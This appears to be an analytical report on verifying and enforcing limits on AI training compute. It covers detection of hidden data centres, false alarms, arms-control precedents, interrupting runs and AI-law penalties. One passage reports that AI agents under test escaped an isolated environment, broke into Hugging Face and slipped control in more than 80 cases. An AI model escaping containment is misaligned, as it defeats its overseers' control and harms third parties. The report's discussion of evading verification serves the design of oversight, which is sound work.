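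A chip's location may also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch's list of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the chips, although the list was not meant to include smaller sites.

Satellite images can reveal large data centres. In one test, a program that examined these images recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four of the smaller ones. Small data centres are harder to recognise because they look much like other commercial buildings, whereas large ones have conspicuous cooling equipment. There are also many more small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

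One study concludes that a verifier could find most facilities of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. If somebody did try, the study cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000, although it suggests that one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis using public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, so the true limit is uncertain.

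How much this matters depends on what 10,000 chips can do. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs might use 40 per cent of that capacity. In 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, the chips would perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

That is almost as much as the 3.8 × 10^25 operations Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and three and a half times the EU's threshold. The table shows how long hidden facilities of different sizes would take to reach several thresholds. Apart from the EU and US figures, the thresholds come from proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared.

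| Threshold (operations) | Where it appears | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban in the strictest proposal | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | EU notification; ban in another proposal | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | US reporting rule, revoked in 2025 | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 | Ban in two proposals | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

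A ban on training runs above 10^27 operations would be fairly easy to enforce against hidden facilities. A site with 10,000 chips would take eight years to exceed the limit, and by then the resulting model would have little value. A site with 100,000 chips could exceed it in under ten months but would be much harder to hide. A ban on runs above 10^24 operations would be harder to enforce, because a site with 1,000 chips could exceed that limit in a month, and satellites would probably miss a site that small.

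The threshold therefore affects how certain detection is. A high threshold is easier to enforce but leaves more training unregulated. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect developers to need less computation to reach a given capability as their methods improve. To keep covering the same dangers, regulators would have to lower the threshold, which would make hidden violations harder to detect.

Controlling new chips could at least stop the hidden stock from growing. Besides TSMC, inspectors could watch the three companies that make the special memory these chips need, and ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, they would only need to search for chips hidden before the agreement began.

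The people who build and run a hidden facility might also reveal it. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work alongside the technical methods, partly because these need no new technology. Suppose each person who knows the secret has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one reports it is 95 per cent with 300 people, but only 39 per cent with 50. Small facilities are therefore harder to detect this way too, because fewer people need to know about them. The true chance could be much lower at any size, because real employees don't decide independently and a government could choose loyal staff and threaten all of them.

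### The least-watched route

A violator will presumably go where detection is least likely, as the polluters in Zou's study did. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part.

Suppose that a verifier detects 99 per cent of undeclared runs in monitored facilities and 50 per cent of those in hidden ones. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real rate for hidden facilities. A violator with access to both kinds of facility would use the hidden one, so the chance of detection that matters for deterrence is 50 per cent.

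Suppose an undeclared training run is worth $1 billion to a developer, every detection leads to a sanction, and the chance of detection is 99 per cent in monitored facilities but 50 per cent in hidden ones. The penalty needed to deter the run is about $1.01 billion if the developer can use only monitored facilities, but $2 billion if it can use a hidden one. Raising detection in monitored facilities to 99.9 per cent would not reduce the $2 billion penalty, whereas raising it in hidden facilities to 75 per cent would cut the penalty to about $1.33 billion. Better proofs of training would therefore do little to reduce penalties while the search for hidden sites remained weak. Good monitoring of known sites is still necessary, because without it developers would have no need for hidden ones.

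Baker and colleagues call their rule approximate because a violator also considers cost. If building and running a hidden facility costs $400 million more than using chips the developer already has, the gain from using the facility falls to $600 million and the necessary penalty to $1.2 billion. A developer with no hidden chips and no quick way to get them may face the full 99 per cent chance of detection. The rule fits large states best, since they are most likely to have other places to put their chips.

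The rule also doesn't account for several small violations that could add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a safety margin, for example by setting the limit for each part of the system at half the overall limit.

A second search method can improve the chance of finding a hidden site if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. If satellites and informants each had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing the site, together they would have a 75 per cent chance. A third independent method of the same quality would raise this to about 88 per cent. But a state that was good at keeping secrets would probably make all three methods less effective.

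### How often an alarm would be right

A detection rate is the chance that a violator sets off an alarm. To work out the chance that an alarm points to a violator, the verifier also has to account for how many innocent facilities it is watching.

Take 1,000 monitored facilities, one of which is carrying out an undeclared run. Using the figures from the study of disguised runs, the verifier has an 87 per cent chance of catching it and a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. The expected numbers of alarms are

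- true alarms: 1 × 0.87 = 0.87;
- false alarms: 999 × 0.001 ≈ 1.

The chance that an alarm is right is therefore about 0.87 / (0.87 + 1), or 47 per cent. About half of all alarms would be false, even if the test wrongly flagged only one innocent facility in 1,000.

The result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, about 90 per cent of alarms would be correct, compared with about 37 per cent at 0.15 per cent, the rate in the simulated records. The calculation also assumes only one test of each facility. If the verifier started a new test every day, it could expect about one false alarm a day among the 1,000 facilities.

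Successful deterrence raises the share of alarms that are false. With ten violators instead of one, about 90 per cent of alarms would be correct. With none, every alarm would be false, so a regime that deterred every violation would investigate only innocent companies.

One remedy is to require a second test before accusing anyone. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, an alarm from both would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. However, the chance of catching a violator would fall from 87 per cent with one test to 76 per cent with both. It is also a strong assumption that the mistakes would be unrelated. Innocent work with a regular rhythm that set off one power meter would probably set off another, so the second test should rely on a different kind of evidence, such as network records or an inspection.

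Cankaya warns that false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation. But if a violator can dismiss every alarm as a malfunction, it will face little penalty for being detected. He therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate an alarm and how to decide whether an error or an intentional breach caused it.

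## What must happen between detection and punishment, and how fast?

After detecting a violation, the authorities must attribute it to a developer, make a formal finding and impose a penalty. If they act before the offending training run ends, they can also stop the developer from getting the model, but after that they can only punish.

Suppose a verifier detects 95 per cent of undeclared runs and traces 90 per cent of those to the right party, and the governments concerned then agree to act half the time. The certainty of a sanction is

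0.95 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.43.

For a run that gains its developer $1 billion, the smallest penalty that would deter it is then about $2.3 billion. If every detection led to a sanction, $1.05 billion would be enough, so the steps after detection more than double the required penalty. Perfect detection would lower it only to $2.2 billion, whereas raising the chance of a political decision from 50 to 75 per cent would lower it to about $1.6 billion. On these illustrative figures, better sensors are worth buying mainly if the stronger evidence they provide also makes governments more willing to act.

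### From an alarm to a finding

Arms control specialists distinguish monitoring, which is collecting data, from verification, which is judging whether a party is complying. *Witness for the Prosecution*, from the Arms Control Association, describes that judgment as "made at the political level." The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI warns that satellite photographs and seismograph readings at best identify suspicious activities, and that assessing those activities is far more subjective and depends on the political atmosphere at the time.

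*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example from the nuclear test ban negotiations. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and no seismologist had calculated either one. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

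Daley expects similar disputes about compute thresholds, such as how to add up the compute in a run that a developer has split across several companies or countries. Such a run is also hard to attribute. Baker and colleagues note that the responsible party could be the cloud provider, its customer or a state.

They also suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right. Inspectors would then need to prove only that somebody had refused to open a building or hand over records, which is much easier than proving what 10,000 chips were used for months earlier. Attribution would also be easier, since whoever controls the building is responsible for the refusal. This works only where the rules already entitle inspectors to enter, so they would still have to find a hidden facility first.

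### Why a violator may expect hesitation

The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that governments paid too much attention to detection. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection may not deter violators unless they fear that the consequences will outweigh their gains. He developed the point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", writing that even a very high probability of detection will not deter a country "if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts, 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

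Iklé gave several reasons why a violator might think so. The injured country may consider other policies more important than responding to a past violation. People around the world forget violations quickly. International organisations can help keep up the pressure, but a violator can also exploit their weaknesses. Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to restrain cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and doubted they would work at all without military measures behind them.

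Iklé divided those military measures into restorative and punitive ones. A restorative measure puts the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement, for example by letting it resume the tests it had given up. He thought this a weak deterrent, because a violator who gets caught is no worse off than before the agreement, and one who escapes is better off. In Becker's terms, the authority takes back the gain but adds no fine, so a violator who stands to gain $1 billion and faces a 43 per cent chance of a response still expects to make $570 million.

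A punitive measure goes further and leaves the violator worse off than if there had never been an agreement. It deters more, but it is also harder on the injured country, because the measures Iklé had in mind meant higher military spending and a greater risk of an arms race. A violator may reasonably doubt that the injured country will carry out such a measure.

This is an argument for mild sanctions, because governments are more likely to impose a penalty that does them little harm. Suppose they would impose a $3 billion penalty half the time but a $1.5 billion penalty nine times in ten. With the same chances of detection and attribution as before, halving the penalty reduces the expected sanction by only a tenth, from $1.28 billion to $1.15 billion.

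A restorative measure can also deter more than Iklé allowed if both sides are better off with the agreement than without it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries, in which the only sanction for secretly resuming is that the other country resumes too. In its example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country, secretly resuming without a response is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. A violator who is caught ends up in the race, 1.5 worse off than if it had complied. A 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is just enough to deter, because the expected value of violating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying.

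The threat to resume must also be credible. In Gan's model, the injured country weighs the control over the future it would regain by racing against the added cost and danger of a race. With his numbers, the gain is 1.2 and the loss is 0.8, so it would respond. If control were worth half as much, the gain would be 0.6, and the injured country would do better to wait, as Iklé's violator hopes. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control.

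The historical record mostly supports Iklé. Roberts writes that by 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with standing bodies to handle complaints, and governments had far more ways to respond to a violation than in 1961. Yet he found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without regime change in the offending country. Governments that a violation didn't threaten took little interest in it. For example, Middle Eastern states did little about North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states did little about Iraq's. American allies often disputed American evidence, sometimes with good reason, but Roberts also thinks some found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to help punish the violator.

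The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* looks for lessons in four cases of violation: the Versailles treaty, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea. Deterrence failed in all four. A country that considered cheating but decided against it for fear of the response leaves no violation to study, so looking only at violations probably makes enforcement seem weaker than it is.

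### Penalties that need no fresh decision

Iklé's violator benefits when other countries can't agree on a response, a problem they can reduce by agreeing on one beforehand. In the US–China agreement that Daley imagines, the parties settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. The Acid Rain Program also set its penalty in advance, with an automatic charge for each excess ton. If automatic penalties made the last step certain in the opening example, the probability of a sanction would rise from 0.43 to 0.86, and the smallest sufficient penalty would fall by half, to about $1.2 billion.

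Somebody still has to make the finding that triggers the penalty, and governments may argue about that finding instead of the sanction. The penalty also cannot follow automatically from an alarm, because even a test that rarely errs could lead to hundreds of wrongful fines a year if verifiers ran it daily at 1,000 facilities.

A wrongful fine can at least be refunded with interest, though by then the developer may have lost customers or had to borrow at a higher rate. Unlike a large company, a small one might go bankrupt waiting for the refund.

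Collecting a fine from a foreign company or an unwilling state is another uncertain step, which deposits would avoid. Every operator of a large data centre would deposit money with a neutral holder, get it back if it kept the rules, and lose it if it was found to have broken them. The deposit would have to be a condition of owning the chips, because nobody would volunteer a deposit for a training run they meant to hide.

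Deposits are expensive even when nobody makes a mistake. If a developer's cost of capital is 5 per cent a year, a deposit of $1.2 billion costs it $60 million a year, less any interest the deposit earns. After a wrong finding, the developer has already lost the money and must argue to get it back. The body that makes the findings should not keep forfeited deposits, because it would then profit from its own errors.

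If licences lapse unless somebody renews them, a violator's chips stop working even when the authorities cannot agree on what to do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) includes revoking compute licences and making chips deactivate themselves among its possible penalties. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further by requiring shutdown without proof of a violation. If its technical body decides that current methods cannot give enough assurance that chips are not doing prohibited work, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

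A mistaken shutdown does more harm the longer it lasts. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would cost some $310 million. Spread over four years of use, that is a little over $200,000 a day, so a five-day shutdown would waste about $1 million of chip time. That is far less than a wrongful fine of $1.2 billion, but it leaves out the losses of customers who depend on the data centre. Nobody can refund the lost time either, and a developer that loses three months to a faulty meter may never catch up with its competitors.

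*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) mentions proposals for hardware that refuses to carry out a prohibited computation or even destroys itself. Unlike a refusal, self-destruction can't easily be undone, and one wrong signal could cost the owner of 10,000 chips $310 million.

The authorities could therefore order a short pause on fairly weak evidence, but should have much better evidence before imposing a large fine or a long shutdown. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar sequence for ambiguous findings, with requests for clarification first, then investigation, a temporary pause and partial penalties.

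They also want several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that nobody can abuse a system that both monitors and controls the chips. This makes punishment less certain, because it brings back almost exactly the hesitation that automatic penalties were supposed to remove. If three parties must all approve, and each independently does so 80 per cent of the time, they will act in only 51 per cent of cases.

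### Time to stop the run

Detecting a prohibited training run does not recover the model if its developer has already copied it. Daley writes that a regime that detects the run only at that stage "provides information, not a warning". He therefore wants checks during training and a rapid process for challenging a suspicious run. He also wants graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access.

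How fast the process must be depends on the size of the violation. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives an accused party five days to answer a concern, and aims to settle disputes within hours or days so that other countries will wait for a ruling instead of acting alone. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations. A facility with 10,000 H100s could pass that limit in three days, before the accused party had to reply. A run ten times larger would take the same facility 29 days, which leaves time for a reply, a ruling and a shutdown if the run is flagged early. In a monitored facility, power meters might flag it within a day. The treaty's rule that unverifiable chips must be turned off could stop the shortest runs if inspectors apply it during the dispute.

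Between states, the deadline may depend on how quickly the violator can catch up with or overtake its rival. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind the leader, and both agree to pause. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, it would need only 8.6 months if it resumed after one year, and 5.7 if it resumed after two. A finding that arrives ten months after the follower resumes would therefore be in time if it resumed at the start of the pause, but too late if it resumed a year later.

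Gan assumes that findings arrive at a constant average rate of m per month, so the chance of one within w months is

1 − e^(−mw).

When w is 12, m must be about 0.032 to give the 32 per cent chance that deters a violator. After two years, when w is 5.7, the same monitoring gives only a 17 per cent chance. Gan's example assumes that the injured country can respond immediately. Three months of deliberation would shorten the window by three months, cutting the chance of a timely response to 25 per cent at the start and 8 per cent after two years, so the same delay does more damage as the window shrinks.

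In Gan's model, a 32 per cent chance of a timely finding is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. If a single success would be a disaster, the verifier needs a much higher chance of catching the run in time than deterrence alone requires.

Rapid joint responses are also less developed than ordinary monitoring. Harack and colleagues judge that after five years of serious effort, states could verify rules on data-centre computations, but only "maybe" agreements to detect and respond to AI emergencies.

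### How interruption lowers the penalty

Becker's model gives the violator the gain in every case and then subtracts the expected penalty. If the authorities may stop the run first, the violator gets the model only some of the time. A violator who cares only about average outcomes then profits if

sG − C − pf > 0

where p is still the certainty of a sanction and f its size, and

- s is the chance of obtaining a usable model before somebody stops the run;
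- G is the value of that model to the violator;
- C is the cost of the run.

G here is the model's value before subtracting the cost of making it. The smallest penalty that deters is (sG − C) / p, or zero if sG is no more than C.

Suppose the model is worth $10 billion, the run costs $1 billion, and the certainty of a sanction is 0.95.

| Chance of getting the model (s) | Expected value of the model (sG) | Expected profit before any penalty (sG − C) | Smallest sufficient penalty |
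|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $9 billion | about $9.5 billion |
| 0.5 | $5 billion | $4 billion | about $4.2 billion |
| 0.2 | $2 billion | $1 billion | about $1.05 billion |
| 0.1 | $1 billion | nothing | nothing |

If the violator always gets the model, making the sanction certain reduces the penalty needed for deterrence by less than $500 million. Stopping four runs in five reduces it by more than $8 billion. Early detection therefore helps mild sanctions deter violations mainly by denying violators the gain, which more certain punishment cannot do on its own.

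The last row is too optimistic because it assumes the violator loses the full $1 billion even when the authorities stop the run early. A developer that owns its chips can use them for something else afterwards. If stopped runs have used only a tenth of their budget on average, the expected cost of trying falls to $190 million, and the penalty needed at s = 0.1 rises from nothing to about $850 million. Without a penalty, such a developer could also keep trying, and ten attempts with a one-in-ten chance each would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Interruption therefore works best if the developer also loses something it can't quickly replace, such as its chips or its licence.

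Stopping the chips may not be enough, because developers save copies of a model while they train it. A copy saved near the end may be almost as useful as the finished model, and a developer could take an earlier copy to another facility and continue training there. If inspectors stop a run but let the saved copies leave the building, they may only delay it.

Hesitation also does more harm here than in the earlier calculation, because a government that cannot decide to punish a violator may also be unable to decide to interrupt the run. The opening figures assumed a 95 per cent chance of detection and an even chance that governments act. Governments can stop a run without knowing whose it is, so at best they stop 0.95 × 0.5, or about 48 per cent, of runs. The violator gets the model the other 52 per cent of the time, and the certainty of punishment is only 0.43. The penalty needed to deter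 the violator is then about $9.9 billion, slightly more than if the authorities never stopped a run but almost always punished it.

If the chips in a monitored facility switched off automatically whenever the verifier detected a run, and every detection came in time to stop the run, s could fall to 0.05. The violator would then expect to lose money even without a fine, at least if it could recover none of what it spent on the run. A device that stops chips by default may therefore be more valuable for interrupting runs than for punishing violators.

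Somebody must be able to stop the run. In a monitored facility, inspectors could make sure the power is shut off, or an authorised body could disable the chips remotely. A hidden facility has no inspectors and may use chips that nobody outside can disable. If a company is hiding the facility from its own government, the police can raid the building. If the government itself is hiding the facility, other countries would have to persuade it to stop, or use sabotage or military force.

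## How large must a penalty be to outweigh the gain from a hidden run?

If punishment is nearly certain, a penalty only has to be slightly larger than the gain from the violation. But that gain can range from saving the cost of some paperwork to achieving military dominance. A few million dollars might deter a company from skipping a filing, while it might take about $2 billion to deter it from releasing a model four months early. Probably no penalty would deter a state that expected a hidden run to make it the world's dominant power. The maximum fines in today's AI laws are high enough to deter many skipped filings, but little else unless the violator is a very large company selling in Europe.

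### Maximum penalties in AI law

The AI laws of the EU, California, New York and Illinois punish missing documents, false statements and refusals to cooperate, but they do not ban undeclared training runs themselves. The owner of a hidden run can therefore be penalized under these laws only if the run involves one of those violations.

The EU has by far the highest ceiling. Under the AI Act's rule on fines for general-purpose models, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, gives false or incomplete information, ignores a measure the Commission has requested, or refuses access to a model for evaluation. Failing to notify the Commission of a model above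 10^25 operations breaks the Act's rules, so the Commission can fine a provider for an undeclared run if the Act covers the model. The Commission must give the provider a hearing and keep the fine proportionate to the gravity and duration of the infringement. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new model and report serious incidents to the state. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. A violation can be a missing document, an unreported incident, a false statement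 about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the company's own framework. The law does not require anyone to tell the state that a training run has begun.

SB 53's civil penalty applies only to developers above the revenue limit. A start-up with billions from investors but few sales could train a model of the same size and would have to produce some of the same documents, but it would face no civil penalty for failing to do so. The law does count the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large developer can't avoid the penalty by giving the run to a small subsidiary.

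New York's RAISE Act punishes nearly the same failures. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* sets the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois chose the same amounts in SB 315, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to pay for an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois therefore raised the certainty of detection without raising the maximum penalties above New York's.

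California and New York had considered penalties ten times as large. Changes to SB 53 cut California's penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. New York reduced its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to the present amounts, bringing them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York and Illinois cannot have fined anyone yet. The European Commission has been able to fine these providers only since August 2026, and no fine under the European or Californian rule appears to have become public by early October.

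California has meanwhile used older laws against OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the suit alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, and seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The case concerns unsafe testing, not undeclared training, and no court has ruled on it. OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

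The total would depend on what the court counted as a violation. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint cites more than 80 cases, all reported by OpenAI, in which agents escaped the company's control during testing. Eighty violations would cost a defendant $200,000, but if the court counted each misled user as a violation, a million of them would cost $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The amount owed under such an order grows with the gain, so there is no fixed cap that a very profitable violation could exceed.

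### Fines compared with the money at stake

Under the g/p rule, even perfect detection cannot deter a violation whose gain exceeds the maximum fine. When the probability of a sanction is 0.95, a fine deters gains of up to 95 per cent of its size.

| Maximum fine | Where it applies | Largest gain it deters |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | California; first violation in New York or Illinois | $950,000 |
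| $3 million | Later violations in New York or Illinois | $2.85 million |
| €15 million | EU, turnover up to €500 million | €14.25 million |
| €150 million | EU, turnover of €5 billion | €142.5 million |
| €1.5 billion | EU, turnover of €50 billion | about €1.4 billion |

To deter a violation worth €1 billion, the Commission would have to threaten a fine of about €1.05 billion, which the law allows only if the company's turnover is at least €35 billion.

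The American penalties are small even compared with the cost of training. Peigné and colleagues used a budget of $100 million for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and a $1 million penalty would add 1 per cent to that. A company could treat the penalty as part of the price of the run, as the parents in Haifa did with the fine for late collection.

The largest developers also handle far more than $1 million. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That averages about $90 billion per company, of which $1 million is roughly 0.001%. These figures are unaudited estimates of investment, and they don't show what either company earns.

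Turnover is also an awkward basis for fining companies that grow quickly. If a developer's turnover has tripled since the last financial year, a ceiling of 3 per cent of last year's turnover is 1 per cent of this year's. A developer with no sales faces a maximum fine of €15 million, regardless of how much its investors have put in or how valuable its hidden model might be.

### A filing that saves compliance costs

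Suppose the tests, legal advice and paperwork behind a safety filing cost $2 million, and a company avoids that cost by not filing. If the probability of a sanction is 0.95, the penalty must be about $2.1 million to outweigh the saving. The EU's ceiling and the $3 million penalty for repeat violations in New York and Illinois are both high enough. The $1 million penalty for a first violation in those states is too low, unless the company has left out several documents and the authority can penalise each omission.

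A smaller penalty is enough to deter a company that files late. If it delays spending the $2 million for six months and could earn 5 per cent a year on the money, it saves about $50,000. New York charges $1,000 a day for failing to file a separate disclosure about the company itself, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, and a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft suggests that Illinois does the same. If that charge applied to the safety filing, it would come to about $182,000 over six months, more than three times the saving. But a company that never meant to file would take almost six years to accumulate $2.1 million in charges.

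False filings may require larger penalties because they are harder to prove. SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the attorney general may have to show what the company knew. If that lowered the chance of a sanction to 30%, the penalty would have to rise to about $6.7 million.

For violations like these, finding the violator is often harder than setting a large enough fine. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, model this as a "compliance game" under India's data protection law. A company complies if

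k < ρ(F + L)

where

- k is the yearly cost of complying;
- F is the fine;
- L is the loss of reputation;
- ρ is the probability that a data breach occurs, comes to light and leads to a sanction.

In an illustration by Darapaneni and colleagues, complying costs 100 million rupees, the fine is 2.5 billion and the loss of reputation is 1 billion. If ρ, the probability of detection, is 0.15, a company that breaks the law expects to lose 525 million rupees, more than five times the cost of complying. It would comply at any ρ above 100/3,500, or about 3 per cent. They conclude that the regulator's ability to detect violations, not the size of the fine, decides whether companies comply.

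That conclusion depends on their numbers, in which the fine and the loss of reputation together are 35 times the cost of complying. If complying cost 4 billion rupees, the company would break the law even if punishment were certain, because the fine and the loss of reputation would total only 3.5 billion. Hiring more inspectors would not change that unless the penalty also rose.

Darapaneni and colleagues also model an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 safeguards each year and has an 80 per cent chance of noticing a fault in each one. The chance of finding a particular fault is 32 per cent in one year and about 69 per cent over three. They recommend automated checks, which would notice more faults at almost no extra cost. But even an auditor who noticed every fault in the safeguards checked would have only a 40 per cent chance of finding a particular fault in a given year if the number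 checked stayed at 8. Yearly audits may be good enough for a filing that stays false for years, but they are poorly suited to catching a hidden training run, which could be over in 100 days.

### A few months' commercial lead

Suppose a company must declare a run and pass safety tests before releasing the model. If it hides the run and skips the tests, it releases the model four months earlier and earns an extra $500 million a month, or $2 billion in total. If the chance of punishment is 95 per cent, the fine must exceed about $2.1 billion to outweigh that gain. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, that is 7 per cent of a year's sales and more than twice the EU's ceiling of $900 million.

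A suspended licence can do much of the work instead. Suppose that when the authority catches the company, it also takes the model off the market until it has passed the tests. The company then keeps only the profit it has already made, which we can call K. With G for the full $2 billion, the smallest sufficient fine is

K + G(1 − p)/p.

The second term covers the 5 per cent chance that the company escapes punishment and keeps everything. Here it comes to about $105 million.

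| When the authority suspends the model | Profit kept (K) | Smallest sufficient fine |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $2 billion | about $2.1 billion |
| After two months | $1 billion | about $1.1 billion |
| After one month | $500 million | about $605 million |
| At once | nothing | about $105 million |

The EU's maximum fine of $900 million would be large enough if the suspension came within about seven weeks of the release. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but seven weeks is a short time to prove a violation and hear the company's side. In New York and Illinois, even an immediate suspension would have to come with a fine 35 times the maximum for a single violation.

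If exposure damaged the company's reputation and cost it $500 million in lost customers, the necessary fine would be $500 million smaller. But the company might also keep customers it won during the four months. If they were worth another $5 billion and a suspension didn't drive them away, the company would need to expect a fine of more than $5 billion even if the authority suspended the model at once.

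Mild sanctions can therefore outweigh the gain from a short commercial lead if the authority acts quickly and its fines rise with the profit from the violation. A fine of $605 million is large, but a company with $30 billion in sales would survive it, and the authority could refund it if it was imposed by mistake. The maximum fines in the three American states are far too low to outweigh that gain.

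### A state that spends billions to cheat

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider a much stronger violator. They imagine an agreement between countries such as the United States and China, in which a government might spend billions of dollars on AI and billions more on evading verification. They warn against assuming that states will use only the methods companies use today, because companies often choose those methods to save money and a state could afford others.

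In this model, a violator can spend money to lower its chance of punishment, so a larger penalty makes violations less attractive but also makes concealment more worthwhile. If a state faces a $500 billion penalty and spending $5 billion on concealment lowers the certainty of a sanction from 0.95 to 0.5, the expected penalty falls by $225 billion, or 45 times the cost of the concealment. For a company facing a $2.1 million penalty for a missing filing, the same reduction in certainty would save less than $1 million, so the company has little reason to spend much on hiding.

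Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement to make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 29 days on 100,000 H100s. A hundredfold delay would stretch it to almost eight years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. The delay deters a state by shrinking the gain from a violation, so no one has to punish a government. Scher and Thiergart don't cover how to design penalties.

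The *Summary* of the proposals published by MIRI, the AI safety institute where Scher and Thiergart did the work, says that some of these measures would be excessive for domestic companies, which tend to be less adversarial and less willing to break the law. The compliance game and this threat model lead to different advice because they concern different violators. The Indian company risks losing 35 times what it could save, while a government may think it could gain far more than anyone could take from it.

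For a rough idea of the scale, suppose a government values lasting military and economic dominance at $5 trillion and thinks a hidden run has a 10 per cent chance of delivering it. The run and its concealment cost $20 billion. The expected gain is

0.1 × $5,000 billion − $20 billion = $480 billion,

so at a certainty of 0.95 the penalty must be about $505 billion. These figures are invented, and a government that thought its survival was at stake might refuse to put any price on it.

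### Punishing a state that has won

Even a penalty of $505 billion may be too small, because a state that gained a decisive advantage could refuse to accept it. Fines, trade restrictions and inspections work only if other countries can impose them. Those countries could no longer do so if the hidden model let its owner defeat their armies or run their economies, and the violator would know this before it started the run.

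Let a be the chance that the run brings a decisive advantage, V the value of that advantage and C the cost of the run. If the run succeeds, nobody can punish the state. If it fails, the state gains nothing and receives a penalty f with probability p. The penalty deters if

aV − C − (1 − a)pf ≤ 0, or equivalently f ≥ (aV − C) / [(1 − a)p].

The table uses the same invented values for V and C, with p at 0.95.

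| Chance of a decisive advantage (a) | Penalty needed if others can always collect it | Penalty needed if they can collect it only after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about $505 billion | about $560 billion |
| 50% | about $2.6 trillion | about $5.2 trillion |
| 90% | about $4.7 trillion | about $47 trillion |

If a hidden run is unlikely to succeed, being unable to punish a successful violator makes little difference to the penalty needed. As success becomes almost certain, the necessary penalty grows without limit. A threat to punish the model's owner later would then not deter the run, but interrupting it would still help, because other countries can act while the model is unfinished.

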